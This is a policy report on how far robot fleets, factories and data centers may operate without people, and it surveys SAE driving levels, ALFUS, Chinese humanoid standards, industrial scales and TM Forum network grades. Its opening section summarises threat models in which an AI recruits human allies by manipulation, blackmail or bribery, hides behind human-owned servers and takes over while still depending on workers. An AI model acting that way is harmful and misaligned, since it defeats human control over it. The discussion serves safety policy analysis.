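# Defining levels of physical autonomy for legal limits on robots, factories and data centers

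## What would a legal limit on physical autonomy be for?

Artificial intelligence runs on chips in data centers that draw power from a grid, and people build, connect, repair and eventually replace nearly all of this equipment. A legal limit on physical autonomy would restrict how far a robot fleet, a factory or a data center may operate without those people. This section examines the case for a limit made by people who worry that an advanced AI might one day act against human interests, rather than the more familiar concerns about job losses and accidents.

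### Dependence as a safeguard

If an AI system turned hostile, or failed so badly that people stopped maintaining it, its physical base would begin to decay, because servers fail and power stations need fuel and crews. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, described the extreme case in a January 2026 essay. An AI that killed everyone before it became self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and multiply itself without humans, would also destroy itself. People therefore have leverage over AI for as long as it needs them. Cotra adds that an AI able to run power plants through robots would still need human crews if nobody had installed the robots. Companies decide what to install and governments can regulate those decisions, so a law might keep AI dependent on people even after the technology to replace them exists.

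The main doubt is that an AI's dependence on people may not give them control over it. An AI could pay, deceive or threaten the people it needs. Holden Karnofsky argued in an older Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that AIs without bodies could recruit human allies through manipulation, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment later. Those allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities would see only ordinary human ownership. Cotra concedes much of this and thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Slaveholders depended on the labor of the people they enslaved, and that gave those people little power over them.

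The strength of this doubt depends on how many people an AI would need. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, Cotra guessed that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. Once the figure falls to thousands or hundreds, she argued, a few coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough. Tens of millions of workers spread over mines, chip plants and power grids are much harder to bribe or frighten, and harder still to recruit in secret. The workers' skill also matters, because an AI that can talk any passer-by through a repair can replace whoever refuses. Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical task an AI dictates. Lee thought this would become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he hoped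 people would not put up with it. Preserving a handful of unskilled jobs at the end of an automated chain would therefore protect very little. A law would protect rather more if it kept the necessary workforce large, scattered and skilled.

Even a large workforce has leverage only if it can withstand the effects of stopping. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the robot-safety laboratory Convergent Robotics, argued in 2026 that this becomes harder as machines spread. People lose the practical knowledge to run a process themselves, and builders redesign workplaces around the machines, until society functions badly without them. Any delay may also be short. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay automation inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. Part of her reason is that the industry is lightly regulated, which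 a law of this kind would change, but her estimate is still a reason not to expect too much. Realistically, a limit would provide extra time with a large human workforce still in place, but it wouldn't guarantee control over the AI.

### Who has proposed a limit

The nearest thing to a formal proposal comes from RAND, an American policy research organization, and addresses a different danger. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) suggest that governments could ban completely autonomous end-to-end operations that manufacture, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, where the benefits cannot justify the risk. They would also consider keeping robots out of sensitive settings if the robots combine mobility, dexterous manipulation and enough onboard computing for an AI of human-level generality. Another option is to forbid such an AI from creating or downloading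 robot control software unless a person authorizes and supervises it.

Their main concern is hijacking, since a single software update could put millions of robots under an adversary's control. They mention human dependence on robots only in passing, observing that if robots had taken over repair work, there might be few trained people to restore services after a mass attack by robots. They offer no test for when an operation is "completely autonomous", and they warn that firms could follow the strict wording of a ban while evading its intent.

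The dependence argument itself appears in less formal writing. A reader commenting on Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, proposed banning humanoid and other dexterous robots to make sure "the computers still need us to maintain them", and thought protecting jobs was reason enough anyway. A 2025 blog post, *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, proposes denying AI robot bodies and control of road and sea vehicles. Academic work has mostly raised the question without answering it. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviews policy in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and one of the significant gaps it lists is whether an AI-driven robot should have permission to build other robots.

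Bills in the US Congress address neighboring problems:

- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would bar developers from creating programs capable of surpassing human cognition and performance, according to Common Dreams. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Sanders describing a mind "capable of operating independently beyond our control". That is independence from orders; a machine could have it and still need a repair crew.
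- A bipartisan House bill of July 2026 concerns the means of shutting AI systems down, as its nickname suggests in the announcement from the office of Rep. Lieu, *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*.
- The Senate's draft defense bill would require human judgment over lethal force, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This does limit machine autonomy, but only in weapons.
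- A robot bill of March 2026, which KSL's *US lawmakers to introduce bill to ban government use of Chinese robots* covered, sorts machines by where they come from.

None of these bills, as their sponsors and the press describe them, defines when a robot fleet, factory or data center counts as running without people. The broader "Tool AI" proposal in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* would close off systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable, but it sets no physical threshold either. Current local limits on data centers concern power, water and land.

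### What the words mean

Anyone drafting such a threshold would have to choose among terms that engineers use in conflicting ways. The differences are easier to see in a warehouse robot that rolls along the aisles, fetches bins from the racks and brings them to a table where people pack orders.

Automation means that a machine does a task that a person would otherwise do, whether or not a person watches. If a robot fetches bins while a supervisor walks behind it, the task is already automated. Some engineers use the word more narrowly. IEEE, the engineering association, reserves it for systems that execute a fixed procedure, and contrasts them with autonomous systems, which adjust to unexpected circumstances. The broad sense suits this report better because a fixed procedure can displace human labor as completely as a flexible one.

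The usual reference for autonomy is ISO 8373, the International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), which defines it as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". An intervention is any human act that corrects, restarts, repairs or takes over from the machine. Under this definition, a robot's autonomy depends on its intended task. A robot that can sense where it is, steer around a stray pallet and deliver the right bin with nobody stepping in is autonomous at fetching bins, even if it cannot unload a truck or change its own wheel. If the same robot's task were to keep the warehouse running, it would have hardly any autonomy. Its grade therefore depends on how somebody, usually the maker, has described its task in writing. ISO adds that the degree of autonomy can be evaluated for a particular application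 by the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people. A draft revision, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps the same definition.

A related ISO/IEC standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines autonomy much more narrowly. It calls a system autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. Under that definition, the bin-fetching robot would not be autonomous, even after ten years of working without help, unless it could take up some other job on its own initiative. The standard calls a system "automated" if it works without intervention under specified conditions, and "heteronomous" if it is under outside control or oversight. A statute restricting "autonomous" machines could therefore cover most of a modern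 warehouse or nothing in it, depending on which standard a court consulted. The rest of this report uses "autonomous" in the ISO 8373 sense, the one that fits existing machines.

Now suppose a box falls and blocks the aisle. In remote driving, an operator in another city would steer the robot past it with a joystick. In remote assistance, the operator would instead look through the camera and tell the robot that the left side is clear, and the robot would plan and make the move itself. ISO's draft has a term close to remote driving, "teleoperation" (real-time control of a robot's motion by a person at a distance), but none for remote assistance. Its vocabulary also classes a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot, so a law that covers only "robots" could leave out some machines.

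A robot is unattended when it runs for a stated time, such as an eight-hour night shift, with nobody on site or on watch. The definition needs a stated time because almost any machine can run alone for a minute.

Human dependence is the extent to which a machine or facility would stop or decay if people stopped working on it. In the warehouse, a jammed wheel might disable the first robot within days, and worn batteries would disable the rest over some years. Self-sufficiency is the ability of a set of machines to run, repair and replace itself without human work. No single warehouse robot could have it, because the set would have to include machines that make wheels and batteries, and others that supply those machines.

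### Control, supervision, and repair and supply

The human work behind a machine comes in three kinds. Control is steering the machine or directing its movements. Supervision is watching it, ready to advise, stop it or take over. Repair and supply is all the work that keeps it running, from a mechanic with a spare wheel to the people who make the wheel and deliver the electricity.

A machine can operate without human control or supervision and still depend entirely on people for repair and supply. In his debate with Cotra, Lee describes a robot that works for a week, until a motor in its elbow grinds down and it has to go back to the factory. Nobody needs to steer or watch it during that week, but afterward it is useless unless a person repairs it. Lee also cites Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he reported on them six years earlier but have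 not. He suspects that the labor of maintaining them is part of the reason. He generally expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire someone to do the rest, such as carrying parts to the robot or fixing it when it breaks.

The distinction matters because software can replace some human work much faster than other work. An AI good enough to drive the warehouse robot could replace a remote driver, or the person watching the screens, through a software update, but it would need a body to change a wheel. The safeguard argument therefore rests mostly on repair and supply work, which familiar grading schemes tend to leave out. The SAE levels for cars, for instance, sort vehicles by who drives and who must stand ready to take over.

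### Why safety law does not answer the question

Most existing law on robots exists to prevent injuries. Alt and colleagues describe current standards as mechanical, aimed at preventing collisions that exert dangerous force. According to Perlo and colleagues, the EU's Machinery Regulation covers matters from materials and emergency stops to the risk of someone becoming trapped inside a machine, while EU drone rules require a person to act as remote pilot and take responsibility for each flight. A drone operator could meet that requirement even if machines did all the repairs.

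The same priority shapes the definitions. The Machinery Regulation counts mobile machinery as autonomous if it has a mode that ensures all essential safety functions in its working area without an operator's permanent interaction. *Autonomous systems*, from the Bavarian digital research institute bidt, objects that a machine would stop being "autonomous" as soon as one of those functions was no longer guaranteed, when it would be more natural to say that it had stopped being safe. This flaw would be serious in a law about dependence, because a fleet that ran and repaired itself for months could fall outside the definition if its brakes were faulty.

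A legal limit on physical autonomy would address whether a machine can keep working without people, whereas safety law addresses whether it is safe without them. Suppose the warehouse robot's drive motor begins to fail. Vermeer and colleagues recommend that a robot in this condition go to a place where it can safely remain until someone retrieves it, such as a marked corner of the room. Parking there removes most of the safety risk, but a mechanic still has to come. If another robot comes instead, tows it to a bench and fits a new motor, the warehouse is no more dangerous than before, but a human task has disappeared. A safety inspector could not discover this by testing the parked robot, because two identical machines can differ in how much they need people if one works in a building with human mechanics and the other in a building with repair robots.

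## How do the SAE driving levels work, and what do they not measure?

The best-known scale of machine autonomy is for driving. SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries, first published it in 2014 in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving*, usually known in the field as J3016. The scale sorts driving technology into six levels, from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where a system can drive anywhere a person could.

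The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, published in September 2026, keeps the six levels but describes them in plainer words. Level 4, formerly "High Driving Automation", is now automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". Most of the published argument concerns the previous edition, from 2021, which gives the reasoning behind each definition. The 2021 edition credits Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute with most of the original scheme, to which SAE added Level 5. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) traces how the document grew from a technical vocabulary into an account of what people do around these vehicles, including fleet operations and remote assistance centers.

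### The terms behind the levels

The scheme uses five terms. The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning maneuvers and signaling. It does not include choosing a destination or a departure time.

A system counts as driving automation only if it performs part of the driving task on a *sustained* basis, meaning that it keeps operating during events on the road and responds to them. Automatic emergency braking doesn't qualify because it acts only for a moment. Conventional cruise control doesn't qualify either, because it holds a set speed whatever the car in front does. A car with only these two features is at Level 0.

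*Object and event detection and response* means watching the road and reacting to what is there. It includes recognizing a cyclist ahead, preparing to slow down and then slowing down. Systems at Levels 1 and 2 do some of this, but they miss things, so the driver has to keep watching and respond to what they miss.

*Fallback* is the response when the system fails or reaches the limit of the conditions it can handle. A person may take over the driving. Otherwise, the person or the system must bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop such as parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on.

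Those conditions make up the *operational design domain*. It can cover place, weather, time of day, speed and type of road. One of the 2021 edition's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

### Six levels, four questions

With these terms in hand, each level amounts to a set of answers to four questions.

| Level | Who steers and brakes? | Who watches the road? | Who is the fallback? | In what conditions? |
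|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | No set limits |
| 1 | Driver and system share the work | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must be ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

At Level 3, the person may look away from the road but must respond to an alert or to an obvious failure, such as a burst tire. At Level 4, nobody has to respond to anything while the system is driving. Level 5 removes the limits on where, when and in what weather the system can drive, though it may still have to pull over and wait in conditions that a competent driver couldn't handle, such as a blizzard.

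### One car on its way to work

Suppose the owner of a car with several of these features drives to an office. The owner backs out of the driveway by hand, at Level 0, then turns on adaptive cruise control on the main road. This adjusts the car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the owner still steers, so it is Level 1. Adding lane centering makes it Level 2, because the system now handles both steering and speed. The owner has to keep watching the road, since the system may miss a hazard without giving a warning. At this level, you are still driving "even if your feet are off the pedals", according to SAE International's public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022).

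On the freeway, traffic slows to a crawl and the owner switches on a traffic-jam feature. This feature does the whole driving task, including watching the road, and the owner starts reading email. Then the car reaches a crash scene that the feature cannot get past. The feature sounds an alert and keeps driving for several seconds while the owner puts the phone away and takes the wheel. The owner then steers around the wreck. The feature is Level 3 because the owner is its fallback.

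Now suppose the manufacturer improves the feature so that it can always bring the car to a minimal risk condition by itself. The car still drives the same road at the same speed and steers the same way. At the crash scene, it may still prompt the owner to take over, but if the owner has fallen asleep, it pulls onto the shoulder, turns on the hazard lights and calls for help. The feature is now Level 4, although the only change is that it no longer relies on the owner for the fallback.

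To rise above Level 3, a feature must be able to reach a safe outcome without the driver's help in every case within its operational design domain. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, explained this in a 2021 interview with SAE International. A feature that can pull over whenever there is a shoulder, but can't guarantee a safe outcome on a bridge without one, remains Level 3 even if the driver hardly ever has to help.

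### What a level belongs to

A level belongs to a feature and applies while that feature is on. If the car in the example also has a valet feature that parks it with nobody inside, it can pass through Levels 0 to 4 in one morning. The 2021 edition therefore advises against the term "automated vehicles", although a vehicle that only a system ever drives has the same level as its feature. A factory might similarly run unattended at night and with a full crew by day, so a law would have to specify which mode of operation it was grading.

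A feature's level also depends on what its manufacturer designed it to do. According to the 2021 edition, levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and no practical set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. Poor performance doesn't change the level, so a feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 after meeting a road it cannot handle. Similarly, the owner of a Level 3 car is still the fallback after falling asleep. The 2026 edition keeps the principle that roles depend on design rather than on what anyone does.

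This rule makes sense because a level is partly an instruction to the user, and watching a car drive well for a thousand hours would not reveal whether its maker expects someone to be ready to take over in the next hour. The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, an industry research group, developed a method for classifying features, and its *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* notes that correct classification requires the manufacturer's own description of proper use. US federal guidance took a similar approach in 2016. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, manufacturers would determine their own levels, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, would review them and advise a company if it disagreed.

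This works fairly well for a shared vocabulary, but it is a weak basis for a legal threshold because the company that would benefit from a lower grade writes the description that determines the grade. This weakness has been central to disputes over Uber's test cars and Tesla's driver-assistance features.

Classifying by design intent can also make evasion harder. A company testing a Level 4 prototype will normally put a test driver in it who watches the road and takes over if needed. From the outside this looks like Level 2, but the 2021 edition calls that classification incorrect because the finished product will not need the driver. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) likewise treats such prototypes separately from Level 1 and Level 2 features. A law on factories could apply the same principle,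 so that an owner could not bring a plant designed to run without people below the threshold by stationing a watchman inside.

Finally, a higher level does not mean a more capable machine. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on enclosed tracks where nothing can get in their way. A Level 2 system may cope with city streets, highways and rain across most of a continent, yet the shuttle has the higher number because nobody has to watch it. SAE says the numbers only name different divisions of labor, and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. It also asks people to state the operational design domain alongside the level, because neither describes a feature properly without the other. A statute that applies "at Level 3 and above" treats the levels as a ranking, so it would cover the shuttle but not the Level 2 car.

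### How laws use the levels

The 2021 edition of the SAE levels lists several purposes, including clarifying the driver's role, providing a framework for technical specifications, making communication easier and "answering questions of scope" for people who write laws and regulations. Yet it also describes the levels as technical rather than legal, and descriptive rather than normative. SAE seems to intend that lawmakers may use the levels to define which vehicles a law covers, but must look elsewhere for what to require of those vehicles.

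California is the main example. Its Department of Motor Vehicles requires permits to test or deploy vehicles that can operate at Levels 3, 4 or 5, but not for Level 2 features. The requirement therefore depends on whether the driver or the system watches the road. If it started at Level 4, it would depend on which of them is the fallback, and the first version of the traffic-jam feature would not need a permit. According to the 2021 edition, some other state legislation also uses "autonomous" to mean roughly Level 3 and above. NHTSA's 2021 federal crash-reporting order covers Level 2 systems as well. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't use the levels and sets its own test for self-driving.

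China's driving levels have the same numbers as SAE's and similar names. China has published the final text of its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which is due to take effect in July 2027, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). The levels determine which systems the standard covers, though it excludes automated parking. The safety requirements are separate. *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026), in 经济参考报 (Economic Information Daily), reports that a system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver. A Level 3 system must also monitor whether the driver is able to take over.

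### Criticisms and the committee's replies

Safety engineers complain that a level can sound like a mark of quality, even though a feature could meet the definition and still be dangerous. The usual example is Level 2, which relies on a person to supervise a system that seldom makes mistakes. People are bad at this, and their attention drifts more as the system improves. SAE answers that J3016 sets no requirements and does not rate performance, and the 2026 edition states that it is not a safety standard. That is a fair defense of the document, but it does not help a legislator who has relied on the levels to keep people safe.

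An unnamed expert told The Autopian, a car website, that the standard sets no clear parameters for when a Level 3 handover should happen, how long it should take or what would make it successful. The 2021 edition does say that the system should keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the alert and allow enough time for an appropriate response. Wendling added in the SAE International interview that a Level 3 vehicle has to deal with urgent dangers itself before it hands over, a principle that Germany had already put into law. None of these requirements specifies an exact number of seconds. China's regulators seem to have set one. Ji Xuehong, an automotive researcher at North China University of Technology, told 经济参考报 that under China's new standard, responsibility passes to a driver who has not taken over within ten seconds of the prompt.

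Carmakers and suppliers have found the levels too coarse, and some advertise "Level 2-Plus" for systems that seem to fall between Levels 2 and 3. Wendling rejected the term because the person in the driver's seat either has to pay attention or doesn't. The 2021 edition rules out fractions such as 2.5 for the same reason. Whole levels are useful in law, where it must be clear who is responsible at a given moment. They also hide progress, since a Level 3 feature that needs a driver's help every day has the same number as one that needs it once in ten years.

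Wendling answered the broader criticism that the scheme confuses the public by saying that J3016 is an engineering document and a convention, which "could be other than it is" but is at least consistent. She also conceded that her colleagues had never found a correct way to show object and event detection and response in a graphic. SAE seems to have taken the complaint seriously, since the 2026 edition has plainer descriptions, but it warns readers that these are not the definitions. An agency that copied the short descriptions into a regulation would be using them as definitions, which SAE never intended.

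### What the levels leave out

The levels cover control and supervision but almost no repair or supply work. The 2021 edition lists repair and maintenance under "fleet operations", along with making sure vehicles are ready for service, dispatching them, and handling breakdowns and emergencies. Charging and cleaning presumably count as readiness. A vehicle's level does not depend on who does any of this work, so a Level 5 taxi may still need a person to plug it in every night, wipe its cameras and replace its tires.

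Remote staff affect the level only if they drive. Wendling, for example, classes a taxi as Level 3 if it needs remote driving to get past a double-parked van, and as Level 4 if remote assistance is enough. The levels don't measure how many people work in the operations center or how often a vehicle needs their help. A taxi that needs advice at every second junction can have the same level as one that needs it once a year, provided each does its own driving and fallback.

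Fallback is also defined narrowly and doesn't include recovering the car. At Level 4, it can end with the car on the shoulder, calling for assistance. The car then has to be rescued, like the warehouse robot parked in its corner. The car's SAE level is the same whether a mechanic or another robot rescues it.

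## How do robots, factories, process plants and telecom networks grade their autonomy?

Engineers outside the car industry have written autonomy scales for robots, chemical plants and phone networks, several of them based on the driving levels. The machines these scales grade are closer to those a legal limit would cover. But a plant or network is hard to grade because it does many different jobs at once and may need people for only some of them, a problem that mostly doesn't arise in driving.

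### ALFUS: three scores for one robot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began sponsoring a working group on unmanned systems in 2003, with members from government laboratories, the armed forces and their contractors. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) sets out what the group had agreed on and the many points it had not.

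ALFUS scores a machine separately on human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. Huang and colleagues use the example of a washing machine to explain why. It runs a wash cycle without human help, but that alone doesn't make it highly autonomous, because washing clothes in a sealed drum is a simple task in a simple environment.

The human independence score depends partly on time. The evaluator divides the time operators spend interacting with the machine by the length of the mission. If an operator spends 48 minutes of the warehouse robot's eight-hour shift guiding it around fallen boxes, the ratio is 10 percent. ALFUS's scale runs from Level 0, which means remote driving, to Level 10, which means almost no interaction. A ratio between 6 and 35 percent corresponds to Level 7, 36 to 65 percent to Level 4, and 66 to 95 percent to Level 1. The score also depends on how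 much of the plan people wrote beforehand, how hard the operator has to work, and how general the orders are. For example, an operator who tells the robot to clear an aisle leaves more decisions to it than one who picks its route.

Mission complexity rises with the number of subtasks, the precision they require and the need to cooperate with other machines or change plans along the way. For environmental complexity, the group proposed a ratio:

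environmental complexity = choices open to the robot ÷ choices that achieve its task

In a flat, empty field every move is good, so the ratio is 1. If only one route in twenty leads through a pile of rubble, the ratio is 20, and if no route does, it is infinite. The group added a separate rating of difficulty because the ratio doesn't capture how hard a route is to follow. A robot crossing a bridge may also have a ratio of 1, but the crossing is much harder if the bridge is barely wider than the robot. The group left many of the other scales undefined.

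A law could use separate scores, as ALFUS does. A threshold based on human independence alone would cover washing machines, and adding mission complexity would exclude them. But ALFUS, like the SAE levels, doesn't count maintenance. Supervisors, teammates and operators affect a robot's level of autonomy, while mechanics, developers and bystanders don't. If a mechanic spent two hours after every shift replacing the warehouse robot's motor, its human independence score would stay the same.

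### China's standards for humanoid robots

Much of the recent work on grading humanoid robots comes from China, where companies had developed more than 400 models by July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The China Institute of Electronics released a grading standard in 2025, which a robotics center in Beijing had led. China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025) describes five levels, L1 to L5, and four dimensions of ability:

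- perception and cognition
- decision-making and learning
- execution and performance
- collaboration and interaction

The standard borrows from the driving levels, but it grades how well the robot perceives, plans, moves and cooperates rather than how people and machines divide the work. These four dimensions contain 22 primary indicators. An examiner can test the robot's abilities, which is an advantage over a level that the manufacturer assigns. But a robot could do well in all four dimensions and still depend on a person to replace a worn joint.

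China's official standards for grading robots are still being developed. SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* lists a national project on grading embodied intelligence, meaning AI that acts through a physical body, as canceled. In August 2026 China's industry ministry called for standard methods of grading humanoids in a draft plan for at least 100 standards by 2028. In November it issued five humanoid robot standards that cover, among other subjects, how to evaluate intelligence, according to 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026).

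Standard tests are further along. *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (郭, 2026) reports that a method for testing embodied AI, in simulation and in the real world, took effect on June 1, 2026. It specifies how testers set up the environment, build a library of tasks and calculate the results. The first six national standards for humanoids take effect in April 2027, and 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives some of their figures. A robot must grasp rigid objects with one arm at least 90 percent of the time, and fragile or easily deformed ones at least 85 percent of the time. It must also walk at least one meter per second on level ground without a load. E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing center, described these figures as minimum requirements.

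A new Chinese standard gives each humanoid robot a single identity number that nobody can change from manufacture to scrapping, 郭 reports, and it also covers maintenance and recycling. The numbering rule may prove as useful to a regulator as any autonomy grade, because a law that limited the size of robot fleets would need a register of this kind to count the robots.

### Process plants and factories

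Thomas Gamer and Alf Isaksson of the engineering company ABB proposed an autonomy scale for industry in an opinion piece called *Autonomous systems*. They based it on how much of the task the system performs and what role remains for people. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, has a scale for process plants, which make chemicals or fuel in a continuous flow.

| Level | ABB | Yokogawa |
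|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy, though low-level automation may be extensive | Manual or semi-automatic, with many paper instructions |
| 1 | The system supports the operator's decisions | Same description as Level 0 |
| 2 | The system takes control for limited periods when an operator asks | The system runs most production processes; people supervise and handle anything abnormal |
| 3 | The system takes control in certain situations; people confirm its solutions or act as fallback | Some components learn and adapt; people coordinate them |
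| 4 | The system has full control in certain situations; people at most supervise | Most subsystems run and coordinate themselves in specific conditions; operators take over outside them |
| 5 | The system has control in all situations; people may be absent | The whole plant operates without human interaction |

The level numbers on these scales match more closely than their definitions do. A conventional refinery, where controllers hold temperatures and pressures steady and operators deal with upsets, is at Level 2 on Yokogawa's scale. On ABB's scale it could be at Level 0, because Gamer and Isaksson don't count low-level automation, however much of it there is. A statute that specified only "Level 2" would therefore be ambiguous even within one industry.

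Gamer and Isaksson draw their main dividing line between Levels 2 and 3. A person remains in active control up to Level 2 and is passive at most from Level 3 upward. An autopilot that steers a ship along a set route under a responsible captain is at Level 2. A machine that drills holes in a mine and loads them with explosives, alerting a remote operator only in exceptional cases, is at Level 3. They describe Level 5 as an aspiration.

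Plattform Industrie 4.0, a German network of government, industry and labor organizations, published a very similar scale in 2019. At its Level 3, too, a person confirms the system's solutions or acts as a fallback, and at its Level 5 nobody has to be present. These general scales need to be made more specific before anyone can apply them. *Industrie-Sicht auf Autonomie*, an article on industrial plants, proposes a process for adapting a general taxonomy to each application, and ABB was working on detailed levels for ships, mines and other settings.

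People do three kinds of work on equipment such as a distillation column, the tall vessel in which a chemical plant separates liquids by their boiling points. Operation means adjusting the valves and heat. Engineering means designing the column's control system and changing it when the plant switches to a new product. Maintenance means finding a leaking pump and replacing its seal.

ABB and Yokogawa both set out clear stages for handing over operation. At ABB's Level 3, the system might propose a new valve setting for an operator to approve, and at Level 4 it would make the change itself in the situations it can handle. Only Yokogawa's descriptions mention maintenance. The control system assists with it at Level 2, and the subsystems work together to optimize it at Level 4. Optimizing maintenance could mean choosing the best day to replace the seal while a mechanic still does the work. Neither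 company sets out stages for handing over engineering. Yokogawa's Level 5 plant requires "no human interaction", but that description is about how the plant operates, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that it doesn't apply to the repair crew.

Yokogawa and the materials company JSR announced in March 2022 that an AI had controlled a distillation column at a working chemical plant in Japan for 35 days in a row. It adjusted valves that operators had set by hand because conventional controllers could not manage them. The trial is good evidence that software can take over skilled control work for weeks. But it automated only the operation of one unit, and people had designed and trained the controller.

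### How TM Forum grades a phone network

The telecom industry has gone furthest in turning autonomy levels into a certificate companies can earn. TM Forum, its trade association for network operators and their suppliers, divides running a network into five activities. When a phone mast slows down, *awareness* is noticing the problem, *analysis* is finding the cause, *decision* is choosing a remedy and *execution* is carrying it out. *Intent* is the goal these activities serve, such as keeping every customer's connection above a certain speed. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) shows who performs each activity at each level.

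| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3 | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

The International Telecommunication Union's 2020 recommendation uses a related scheme, also with six levels and five activities, which it calls demand mapping, data collection, analysis, decision and action implementation. TM Forum based its questionnaires on grading standards from 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, and from the European standards body ETSI. It then added weights and detailed scoring criteria.

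Execution is the first activity to pass fully to the system. This would be surprising in a factory, but in a network execution mostly means changing settings by remote command. TM Forum puts physical work, such as installing equipment or swapping a faulty circuit board, in a separate category called site operations. At Level 4, the control room's work is automatic from end to end, but a technician still visits the site, ideally only once per job. At Level 5, robots would "in principle" take over those visits.

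Level 4 still changes the technician's role. TM Forum wants an AI assistant to guide technicians so well that they need no help from other people. Technicians would still do the physical work but might need less knowledge of their own, a change the level doesn't measure.

TM Forum's 2023 evaluation method, summarized in *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology*, can grade a network or part of one. In practice, evaluators first pick an operation and a network domain. For example, they score fault management in the radio access network (the masts and equipment that connect phones) separately from fault management in the core network, which routes the traffic. Telecoms Tech News (2026) points out that operators' press releases often don't mention that a level covers only part of the network's operations, although in TM Forum's own table, Level 4 applies to "select scenarios".

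To earn a certificate, an operator first grades the chosen operation with TM Forum's questionnaire. Evaluators trained and certified by TM Forum conduct the assessment and submit it to TM Forum for validation. TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025) announced the validation service after a pilot with six operators, including China Mobile and Denmark's TDC Net. About two dozen operators had tried the questionnaires in 2024, and their first results showed that TM Forum had to revise the questions before it could compare scores. Most of those operators then repeated the evaluation.

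### NBN Co's Level 4

NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, earned the country's first Level 4 validation in June 2026. The certificate covers only service assurance for a single service on the fixed wireless network, which connects rural homes by radio. The validated operation mainly deals with atmospheric ducting, in which weather bends radio signals so that they interfere with one another and slow customers' connections.

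Ericsson (2026), which supplied the software, says that people set a general goal for the service and an AI agent turns it into specific tasks. The system then monitors the network, predicts where performance will drop, works out the cause and compares possible remedies. It applies one and can undo the change if necessary. TM Forum gave the system the highest available mark in all eight areas it examined, for an overall score of 4.0.

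This is substantial autonomy, because the network covers 800,000 homes and businesses and nobody has to approve each adjustment. But nobody could tell from the certificate what happens when a storm knocks over a mast. Ericsson says the system works without human intervention "in the standard operational flow", which excludes an unknown number of unusual cases. Telecoms Tech News suggests asking what counts as non-standard, how often it happens and who is on duty when it does, which would be good questions for an inspector too. The research firm TeckNexus tracks 50 operators and says none has removed the human reviewer who handles exceptions.

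TM Forum's target for fault management is for operators to handle at least 90 percent of "sub-scenarios" automatically. The target counts kinds of fault rather than individual faults, so an operator could meet it and still keep people busy all day if the remaining 10 percent included the most common kind.

### One industry, several answers

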